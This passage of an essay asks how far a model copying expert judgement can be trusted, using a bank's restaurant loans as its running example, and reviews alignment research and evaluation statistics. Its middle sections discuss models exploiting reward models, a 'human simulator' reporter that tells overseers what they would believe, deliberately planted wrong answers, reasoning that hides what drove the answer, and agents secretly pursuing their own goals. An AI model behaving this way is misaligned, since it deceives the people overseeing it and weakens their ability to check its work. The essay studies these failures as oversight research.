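Asking the expert for her reasons would rule out most of the 4,096 rules if her stated reasons are the real ones. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave evidence in 1977 that they often aren't. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but they explained their choice by quality, and nobody mentioned position. Stated reasons can be accurate, as they were in Yntema and Torgerson's ellipse experiment after days of corrected practice.

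### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Most work on extending copied reasoning beyond what the experts could reach themselves now comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed an idealised version called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he too had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano offered this as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

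Suppose Hugh has to decide whether a restaurant chain can repay a large loan. He asks one copy about the leases, another about the accounts and a third about the competition, and each of them splits its question among three more copies. With four levels of copies below Hugh, the decision involves 121 answers, including his own, although no copy does more than a few minutes' work.

If each answer is right 99 percent of the time and any error makes the final result wrong, Hugh's final result is right only 30 percent of the time. He can have several copies of himself answer each question and take a vote, but if he has always misunderstood one kind of lease clause, every copy will misunderstand it too, and the vote will not reveal the error. HCH can only remove errors that Hugh would recognise after more thought, or that vary from one attempt to the next.

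HCH also requires that a hard question can be divided into questions a person can answer quickly. This is plausible for a loan decision, but less so for skills that depend on recognising patterns. The nurses who could tell that a newborn had an infection did not at first know which cues they were using, so they could not have asked a different copy to check each cue.

A real system would have to use a model that predicts Hugh imperfectly. Christiano noted that such a system cannot be more capable than its predictor, and said he did not know whether it would even be as capable. His practical proposal, called amplification, works in rounds. Developers train a model to imitate a person's answers, then let the person use several copies of the model to answer harder questions. They train the next model to imitate the person working with these copies, and repeat. Each round could let the model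 answer harder questions, but it could also pass on mistakes from the last round, as with the copy that gradually drifts away from the situations in an officer's records.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification in 2018 on small algorithmic problems, and the model learned to solve them without being given the answers to the hard ones. A simple program stood in for the person and always divided the problem correctly, whereas correct division is the most doubtful assumption for human experts. Developers now often have language models divide work among copies of themselves, but mostly on tasks such as programming, where tests can check the result.

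### Supervising steps or results

Ought's 2022 essay makes a broader case for copying how people reason. It distinguishes process-based AI systems from outcome-based ones. In a process-based system, developers divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step. In an outcome-based system, they train the whole system to produce good final results, regardless of how it reaches them. For example, an AI business adviser trained on later profits would be outcome-based, while one that imitates decisions that look good to a well-informed person before the results are known would be process-based.

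The first argument for supervising the process is that some outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the results of a thirty-year policy that must be chosen now. The second argument is that a system trained to raise a measure of success may exploit the measure's flaws, as language models do with reward models. Ought thinks such exploitation could eventually be catastrophic, and that developers can avoid it if people understand the role of every component.

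Ought concedes that systems trained on results have repeatedly beaten structured ones in vision and language. It hopes that a process-based system could stay process-based by rejecting any change that makes its parts harder to understand. A commenter raised a convincing objection, asking why the system's maintainers would add that requirement when they would be under strong pressure to improve its results. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to win because different products can share the cost of a component. Someone replying to Ought's essay on LessWrong suggested that people's limited supervision time might be better spent specifying the desired outcome.

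Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that rewarding a model only for right final answers to school mathematics problems produced about as many right answers as supervising its steps, with less labelling. But sound reasoning required supervision of the steps, or a model that imitated such supervision. Their best system cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 percent, the previous best, to 3.4 percent. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge each step of a solution and another to judge only the final answer. Given 1,860 attempts at each of a set of harder problems, the first model picked a right solution 78 percent of the time and the second 72 percent.

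Developers have since put more effort into rewarding results. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that training a model almost entirely on whether its final answers were right raised its score on a difficult mathematics exam from 16 to 71 percent. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step and judge whether it was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the judge. This is strong evidence for outcome training where answers are known. The bank can't use outcome training for its restaurant loans, because there are no repayments to check the model's answers against.

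### Instructions that a person would find plausible

A model trained on data about millions of firms may have learned something about restaurants that no officer knows. The bank would like to use that knowledge without relying on the model to extrapolate by itself. Beth Barnes, working with Christiano at OpenAI, describes a way to do this in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

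Her example is a set of labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and a second, unlabelled set in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". This rule fits the labels as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" does, but it fails when the husky is on grass. People would find the rule about the dog's appearance far more plausible before seeing any photographs.

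Imitative generalisation uses this preference. A computer searches for a set of written instructions z that gets the highest score on

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give to label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ if they followed those instructions. Models trained to imitate people's answers supply both numbers, since nobody could rate millions of instructions by hand. Suppose the two husky rules explain the labels equally well, but people consider the wolf rule 1,000 times as plausible. The wolf rule then scores higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. People use the highest-scoring instructions to label some of the second set, and a final model learns to imitate their labels on photographs of the same kind.

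The model therefore never has to extrapolate to a new kind of case, because people do that using what it has found. But it is hard to put that knowledge into a form people can use. Barnes points out that explaining in words how to recognise a dog breed may work worse than showing examples, and that it is unclear how anyone would write instructions for predicting how a protein folds. An alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what each part detects, but a note could be wrong and still fit the training data. For example, a part labelled "husky" might detect snow. She calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Interpretability researchers have since become much better at labelling parts of language models, which would help with annotating a network, but a label that fits ordinary examples can still mislead on unusual ones.

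The method also depends on people's sense of what is plausible. If officers wrongly think a certain kind of cash business is unlikely to be safe, the search will avoid instructions that treat it as safe unless the data strongly support them. The method replaces the model's odd assumptions with the experts' own, including any that are mistaken.

### Reporting what the officer would believe

Developers can train a model only on questions whose answers people can judge. Barnes is concerned that the model may learn to give the answers people would give, and continue to do so even when it has the information to answer correctly.

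Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this problem precise in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a "reporter" that answers questions about the vault, and train it on cases where people can tell from the camera what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly in training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

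Suppose the bank's model has detected a pattern in a restaurant's invoices that usually means fraud, but the officer would consider the invoices genuine. If the bank trained the model on the officer's answers and asks it whether the invoices are genuine, the model will probably label them genuine, as a good copy of the officer should. A perfect copy of an expert is a human simulator. It can be useful where the expert is reliable, but it can't give the bank an answer the officer would not have believed.

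Better supervision reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the developers hire sharper observers or let them consult copies of a model, the simulator can imitate those observers instead. The observers will still misjudge some cases, and the two reporters will differ on them.

One approach is to look for the right answer inside the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models in 2023 to make systematic mistakes whenever a question contained the name "Bob". They then fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activity on easy questions. On harder questions about Bob, the best classifier recovered 75 percent of the gap between the untruthful and the truthful setting, so the models still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. The researchers had planted these mistakes, though, and the models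 were far weaker than current ones. A model that has learned to predict people's mistakes from ordinary text may represent what people believe as clearly as what is true, and a classifier could find the beliefs instead of the truth.

### When the written reasoning leaves out the reason

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so an expert could check each step. The argument from steps requires this kind of check, but the check is useful only if the written steps produced the answer.

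In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reports what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. On a harder set of questions, the rates were lower, by a relative 44 percent for Claude and 32 percent for R1. If this pattern is general, written reasoning is least informative on difficult cases, where an expert would most want to check it.

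The test used hints that a model can use without much thought. Later that year, the evaluation organisation METR examined more complicated hints and found that models almost always showed their use of the hint when they had to work it out in writing. A long calculation that a model cannot do without writing it out is therefore better evidence of how it reached an answer than a paragraph explaining a preference. Expert judgements about borrowers or research proposals are often closer to explained preferences than to long calculations.

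A model can also perform a step correctly without using the result. In the emergency triage study, models could pick out late warning signs when asked but hardly used them when choosing an urgency level. An evaluator who tested only the separate steps would have judged the models competent.

### Problems harder than the examples

Even faithful reasoning has to work on harder problems. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues trained language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on competition questions sorted by difficulty. Between 500 and 1,000 examples of long, careful reasoning were enough to raise the models from the easy questions to the medium ones. On hard questions, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent however many examples the researchers added, and the models often made mistakes at individual steps. The models nearly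 always failed the hardest questions, which needed unusual approaches.

The first two results fit the arithmetic of chained steps. A model picks up a solution style quickly, but longer solutions need a lower error rate at each step, and more examples of the style do not lower it. The third result involves a missing step, as with MYCIN and cholera, because a worked solution teaches the approach its author used. Models have since solved much harder mathematics, so these results do not show a limit on what models can do. But much of that progress came from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and the bank has no such check for its restaurants.

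The teachers in the study were also stronger AI models, not human experts. Their written solutions include the false starts and corrections that human textbooks usually omit. If a bank trained a model on its officers' finished reports, the training data would contain well-organized conclusions but little trace of the ideas the officers tried and dropped.

### Philosophy and safety research

We have to rely most on the argument from steps when no outcome can ever settle a question. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, considers such a case in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He describes philosophy as partly a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people have a rough sense of when a salesman is manipulating a customer, but human practice gives little guidance to an AI system that can predict in detail how someone will react to each possible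 wording. If the system asks people for guidance, the way it asks might itself decide the answer.

Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend such concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He distinguishes whether a system can reason this way (capability) from whether it does (disposition). He expects capability to arrive eventually, since a sufficiently advanced system will be able to predict how people would reason, and he thinks disposition is the main problem. This nearly reverses the human-simulator problem, where the question is one of fact and the bank wants the model to report the information it has, not what the officer would believe. If ethics has no correct answer apart from what people would conclude after good reflection, a model that accurately simulates that reflection gives the right answer.

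To teach this, Carlsmith suggests training on excellent examples of people extending a concept to a case they have actually encountered, rather than on academic papers. He also proposes having people evaluate reasoning they could not have produced, and studying how models' conclusions change as they reflect. These methods largely assume that people can recognise good philosophy. One commenter objected that human evaluations are unsafe against a system optimising strongly to pass them. The commenter also argued that philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong, so a developer would have to either impose one tradition or copy them all. Another warned against defining good philosophy partly by "reflective equilibrium", the method of adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together.

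Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, partly because people presumably know some things about philosophy, and AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets them know these things. This is a reasonable case for expecting AI to match good philosophers on familiar questions. The case is weaker for new questions, because nobody has established which of the philosophers' habits led them to the truth and which led them to disagree, and a system that mimics philosophers will pick up both.

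Research on making AI safe has some of the same difficulty. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith examines how handing this research to AI systems could fail. His later essay distinguishes empirical research from "conceptual" research, whose results are hard to check with experiments or formal methods. For conceptual research, one option is to evaluate whether a system reasons in ways people trust, without looking at its conclusion. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that progress in AI capabilities can be measured objectively, for example by revenue, whereas only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

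Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan to use AI agents as researchers. Developers first build agents that can run experiments and design tests, and confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals. The paper argues that the plan could fail even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Many later tasks would still be "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, so the agents could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong, and developers could release a dangerous system because of it. This is the case in the second table's right-hand column, with much higher stakes. If the agents come from one model, a mistake in how it judges evidence can recur in many parts of the assessment, and the agents that review those parts may make the same mistake.

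Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using the results to get better at evaluating conceptual work. Researchers could practise on questions that once looked conceptual but now have answers, such as old forecasts, and on safety arguments for systems whose failure would do little harm. He admits that researchers can't practise this way on ethics, because people can learn which view later prevailed but not whether it was right.

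## Tests that could justify trust beyond the record

For a bank, trusting a copy means relying on it for a stated kind of case at a stated error rate, with evidence for that rate. For example, the bank might rely on the claim that at most 5 percent of the loans the copy approves for independent restaurants will default. That claim is specific enough for the bank to ask what evidence would support it before it lends, whereas "the copy is good at judging loans" is too vague to test.

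### What agreement leaves open

The bank's most likely evidence is how often the copy agrees with the loan officer. Suppose they agree on 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions, and the officer is right 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 applications, she is right on 800, and the two differ on 100. The copy is right on 700 applications if she is right on all 100 of those, and on 900 if she is wrong on all of them, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

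For the general case, let a be the rate of agreement, p the expert's accuracy, and x the share of all cases on which the two differ and the expert is right. The copy shares the rest of her right answers, p − x. With only two possible verdicts, the copy is also right whenever they differ and she is wrong, which is 1 − a − x of cases. Together:

copy's accuracy = (p − x) + (1 − a − x) = 1 + p − a − 2x

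The share x can't be larger than 1 − a or p. It can't be smaller than 0 or p − a either, because the expert can't be wrong on more disagreements than she is wrong on altogether. Putting the extreme values of x into the formula gives

|a + p − 1| ≤ copy's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − p|

These bounds are useful only if somebody has measured p. Nobody has done so for restaurant loans, so even if the copy agreed perfectly with an officer, the bank would know only that the copy is as accurate as the officer, whose accuracy is unknown.

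The copy's accuracy minus p is 1 − a − 2x, which is positive when the copy is right on more than half of the disagreements. Cases where the copy and the experts agree cancel out, so only the disagreements determine which is more accurate.

### Scoring the disagreements

The bank can run the loan officer and the copy on the same 1,000 applications and check the outcomes only where they disagree. If they disagree on 100, and the copy is right on 60 of those and the officer on 40, the copy is more accurate by 20 cases in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The bank needs 100 outcomes instead of 1,000, but it has to grant every disputed loan, including those the officer would have refused.

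The disagreements alone don't show how accurate the copy or the officer is. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) says that "two tests could agree and both be wrong." The bank therefore also needs to check a random sample of the agreed cases. Suppose it follows up 100 of the 900 agreed applications and finds that both were right on 85. It can then estimate that the copy is right on 765 of the agreed applications and 60 of the disputed ones, or 82.5 percent overall, and the officer on 80.5 percent. With a sample of 100, both figures are uncertain by about 6 percentage points.

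A common shortcut is to correct the disagreements and assume that the agreed cases were right. In the example, this would give the copy an accuracy of 96 percent. The FDA advises against this shortcut, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that it produces biased estimates. The FDA adds that the disagreements alone can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. That is true for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy people a test classifies correctly, because nobody knows how many of the agreed cases are sick. But the disagreements do give the exact difference in overall accuracy, which is 2 points for the bank's 1,000 applications.

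The test also needs a better way to settle disagreements than asking for another opinion. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one and ran a third test on the 86 results that differed. The third test agreed with the new test 55 times and with the established one 31 times. The researchers declined to conclude that the new test was better, partly because the third was another molecular test with its own limits of detection. A bank that asks a third loan officer to settle each disagreement has the same problem, because that officer can also misjudge loans.

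### Labels made independently of the model

When experts have to define the right answers themselves, the FDA recommends that they do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. A study of AI assistance illustrates how much the source of the labels can matter.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. Each student did this twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI model's help. The model had learned from other X-rays in the same public collection, so its training labels and the test labels came from the same source. Measured against the test labels, the model's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, a gain unlikely to be due to chance.

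A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. They graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, meaning between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4 percent alone and 80.8 percent with the model, a difference that, in the main analysis, could be due to chance.

Most of the original gain had come from the 23 doubtful images. Seeing the model's answer raised the students' score against the collection's labels by 7.7 points on those images and by 2.5 points on the rest. Where the panel could not say whether a knee was arthritic, the model had moved students towards the labelling habits it was trained on, which raised their measured accuracy.

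The panel was not a reliable source of truth either. Its members' exact grades agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, and the researchers set it up after noticing that the original labels looked odd. Most of the change came from leaving out the doubtful images rather than from the new labels, since on the same 27 images the original labels also gave a gain that could be chance. But the gain was also not significant when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones either all as healthy or all as arthritic. The same students and model thus appear to show a clear benefit or almost none, depending on who made the labels.

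### Hiding outcomes that are already known

A bank can sometimes test the copy without waiting for new outcomes. It could obtain another lender's old restaurant loans, withhold the repayment records, and have both its officers and the copy rate the loans. The loans would be outside the usual range of both, and the bank could check the ratings against the repayment records the same day.

AI researchers use this method to test whether models can predict the results of experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs and measured how each affected the program's score. Five models predicted the new score from the code and a description of the change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82 percent of the changes and explained about half of the variation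 in the results (R² = 0.49).

The eight tasks behind that average differed widely. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for programs that detect toxic comments and 0.39 for programs that identify dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A good score on one kind of unfamiliar case is therefore weak evidence about another kind. A correction based on one kind may also fail on another. All five models underestimated the size of large changes, but Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models overestimated effects in social science. Scaling up predictions to correct the first error would make the second worse.

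The test outcomes must also be absent from the model's training data. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of .85 with the actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters', and remained accurate for studies that had not been published. Newer models' training data may include those studies, so repeating the test with these models would require new unpublished studies.

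A fair test also gives the experts enough time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, each human prediction came from five experts who together spent more than 45 minutes on it, whereas the researchers in TASTE had about six minutes per proposal. It also helps to ask experts beforehand which cases they think they can judge. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, experts were right on 80 percent of the questions they considered most predictable and 5 percent of those they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment. The models did not identify their own limits comparably well. A bank that recorded its officers' ratings of this kind might learn which restaurant loans to leave to them.

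### Less skilled supervisors, checked by experts

A different test, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, checks whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less skilled group uses the model to do a task without help from experts, and decides when the results are good enough to rely on. Experts check the work only after that. If they find mistakes, the researchers change the method and try again, aiming for one that lets the less skilled group get the task right the first time.

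Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using known answers instead of the experts. Participants could question a chatbot while they answered exam questions or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
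| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the chatbot, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, but they were poor at telling when they were right. On the exam questions, 84 answers received the vote's highest confidence level, 99 percent, but only 81 percent of them were correct. The conditions were also easier than real supervision, because Bowman and colleagues told participants the right answer after each question. The researchers also left out two of the ten participants, who had done so well alone that they hardly needed the chatbot.

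Chatbots have improved a lot since then, and researchers now test more structured kinds of help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about science and technology. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of people without expertise from 41 to 58 percent, while talking to a single model that argued for one answer didn't help. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. They chose between two answers, so 58 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

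The debates did not reliably help weaker AI judges, and adding more of them did not help either. A more cooperative format may work better for them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find exactly where they disagreed. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent after a standard debate.

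Sandwiching works only where experts can check the result. The bank could have junior officers assess farm loans with a model and ask its farming desk to check their assessments. But it has no restaurant desk, so it would have to assume that a method that worked for farms also works for restaurants. The corresponding assumption about AI systems gets weaker as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such methods in production.

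### Waiting for the outcome

The bank can also record the copy's predictions for new restaurant loans, seal them, and later compare them with repayments. Outcomes that haven't happened yet can't be in any model's training data. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) scored models this way on questions from a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. The leading models of the time appeared to do better than the human crowd, but they were significantly worse than a group of forecasters with good records.

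Waiting for outcomes is slow, and newer models have already replaced the ones in that study. If restaurant loans take three years to succeed or fail, the bank may have refitted its copy twice by then, and the results will describe a model it no longer uses. It could look at missed payments in the first six months instead, but it would need to know how well those predict default among restaurants.

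### Copies of experts who trained apart

The bank can compare copies without knowing loan outcomes. It fits one copy to its own officers and another to officers at a lender with a different credit manual, then runs both on the same restaurant applications. Whenever their yes-or-no verdicts differ, one of them is wrong, so if the copies differ on 20 percent of applications, their average error rate is at least 10 percent.

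Agreement between two copies sets no corresponding upper limit on their errors, and a pair that agrees more often can be less trustworthy when it agrees. Suppose each copy is wrong on 10 percent of applications. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82 percent of applications and are wrong on 1.2 percent of those. If half of each copy's errors are shared and the other half fall on different applications, they agree on 90 percent and are wrong on 5.6 percent of those.

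The value of the comparison depends on how independently the experts, or the models, acquired their knowledge. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a rule for researchers who use several language models to forecast what a published study found about another model. They should use at least two models from other developers, trained on different text, and if possible one that finished training before the study appeared. The rule is sensible but hard to satisfy, because developers draw on much of the same public text. The six models in the triage study came close to failing it, because they agreed with each other more than with the correct answers.

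### Trials

A prospective trial would test the decisions in actual use. The bank would assign new restaurant applications at random to the officer or the copy and track the outcomes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 8 to 5 percent, it would need more than 1,000 loans in each group. It would also have to count how many loans the officer and the copy each approved, because refusing nearly everyone also reduces defaults. If an institution can't assign cases at random, it may be able to compare lenient with strict decision-makers, or count only the alerts a model gave before clinicians acted, as in the sepsis studies.

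Even a successful trial covers only the people and conditions in it. *Randomised trials in context* summarises the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that although a trial gives good evidence that a treatment helped some of its participants, we need further evidence to claim that it will help people elsewhere.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, retell one of her examples. Researchers compared districts with and without a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and found that it reduced severe malnutrition among young children by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. Families there often used the extra food to replace meals rather than add to them. The programme also taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law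 was in charge.

### 300 loans without a default

Suppose the copy approves 300 restaurant loans and none of them defaults. If the true default rate were e and the loans were independent, the chance of seeing no defaults would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when e is about 1 percent, so the bank can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that. For n cases, the limit comes from

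(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3, and e ≈ 3/n

because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for instance, researchers thought they could study 1,250 patients within two years, and calculated that seeing no liver problems among them would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

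The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 60 of the 300 loans went to restaurants less than a year old, the limit on their default rate is 5 percent, not 1 percent. Somebody must also have looked properly for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports none to ask how thorough the search was and how long it lasted. For example, 300 loans without a default are weak evidence if the bank made them all last month.

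The calculation requires independent cases from the same population as the future ones. Three hundred loans in one town during one good year are much less informative than 300 spread over several towns and years, since a single recession could make many of the loans in one town default together. The limit also doesn't apply to new kinds of applicants. If a tenth of next year's applications come from food trucks, on which the bank has never tested the copy, the copy could be wrong about all of them. The limit on its overall error rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11 percent.

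### Mechanism or outcomes

Researchers disagree about whether knowing how something works can justify trusting it on cases nobody has tested. Drug developers already rely partly on such knowledge. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) reviews ways to use results from one group of patients to support conclusions about another, such as children with a rare disease, when researchers can show that the groups are similar enough. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* favours giving evidence about mechanisms a formal role in deciding whether a drug that worked in a study will also work in the patients who take it.

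The philosopher Daniel Steel has given the most detailed account of how this could work. Researchers first trace the steps from cause to effect in the population they can study. They then compare the two populations only at the steps where a difference is likely. His example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but much less in mice. Mice, rats and humans process it similarly at first, but in a second step mice detoxify it very effectively, whereas rats and humans do not. Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to the danger to people.

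Howick and colleagues object that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which were linked to sudden death. In a randomised trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5 percent of those taking one of two such drugs died of irregular heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 percent of those taking a placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful process that nobody had suspected.

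They also argue that Steel's method is circular, because showing that humans process aflatoxin as rats do requires studying humans, which makes the rat study unnecessary. This objection goes too far. The human evidence came from blood samples, which could show how people process the poison but not how many would get cancer. Researchers still needed the rats for that. Similarly, a bank that checks whether its officers can read a restaurant's lease still needs its record of past defaults.

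The objection about incomplete knowledge is much harder to answer. A list of known similarities can't rule out a difference that nobody has thought of, so mechanisms are more useful for withdrawing trust than for granting it. One known difference can be enough for a warning. For example, the arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. Doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have weaker livers.

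A record of past outcomes isn't enough on its own, because applying it to new cases assumes that they resemble the old ones. Howick and colleagues acknowledge that even simple generalisation depends on a judgement of similarity, and they allow that mechanisms can justify extrapolation when the evidence for them is strong. For example, aspirin helps patients whose stroke comes from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke comes from a burst one, and a doctor can use a scan to find out which kind a new patient has.

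*Composite Likelihoods with Bounded Weights in Extrapolation of Data* (2022) takes a middle position, giving evidence from another population a weight between 0 and 1. If the bank counted each salaried loan as a fifth of a restaurant loan, 300 salaried loans without a default would count as 60 restaurant loans, and the limit would be 5 percent instead of 1 percent. But choosing a fifth requires a judgement about how similar the two groups are. If the weight is too high, the limit will be too low, and the bank could not detect the mistake from the 300 loans.

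Claims about mechanisms can also be tested against outcomes. *Predictive Credit* (2026) scores an AI research agent's explanation by how much it improves forecasts of an experiment's numerical result. A bank could do the same with an officer's theory that restaurants fail mainly because of their leases. It would give forecasters old restaurant files, with and without the theory, and check whether the theory helped them predict which restaurants had closed. If it didn't, the bank would have little reason to rely on the theory for new loans.
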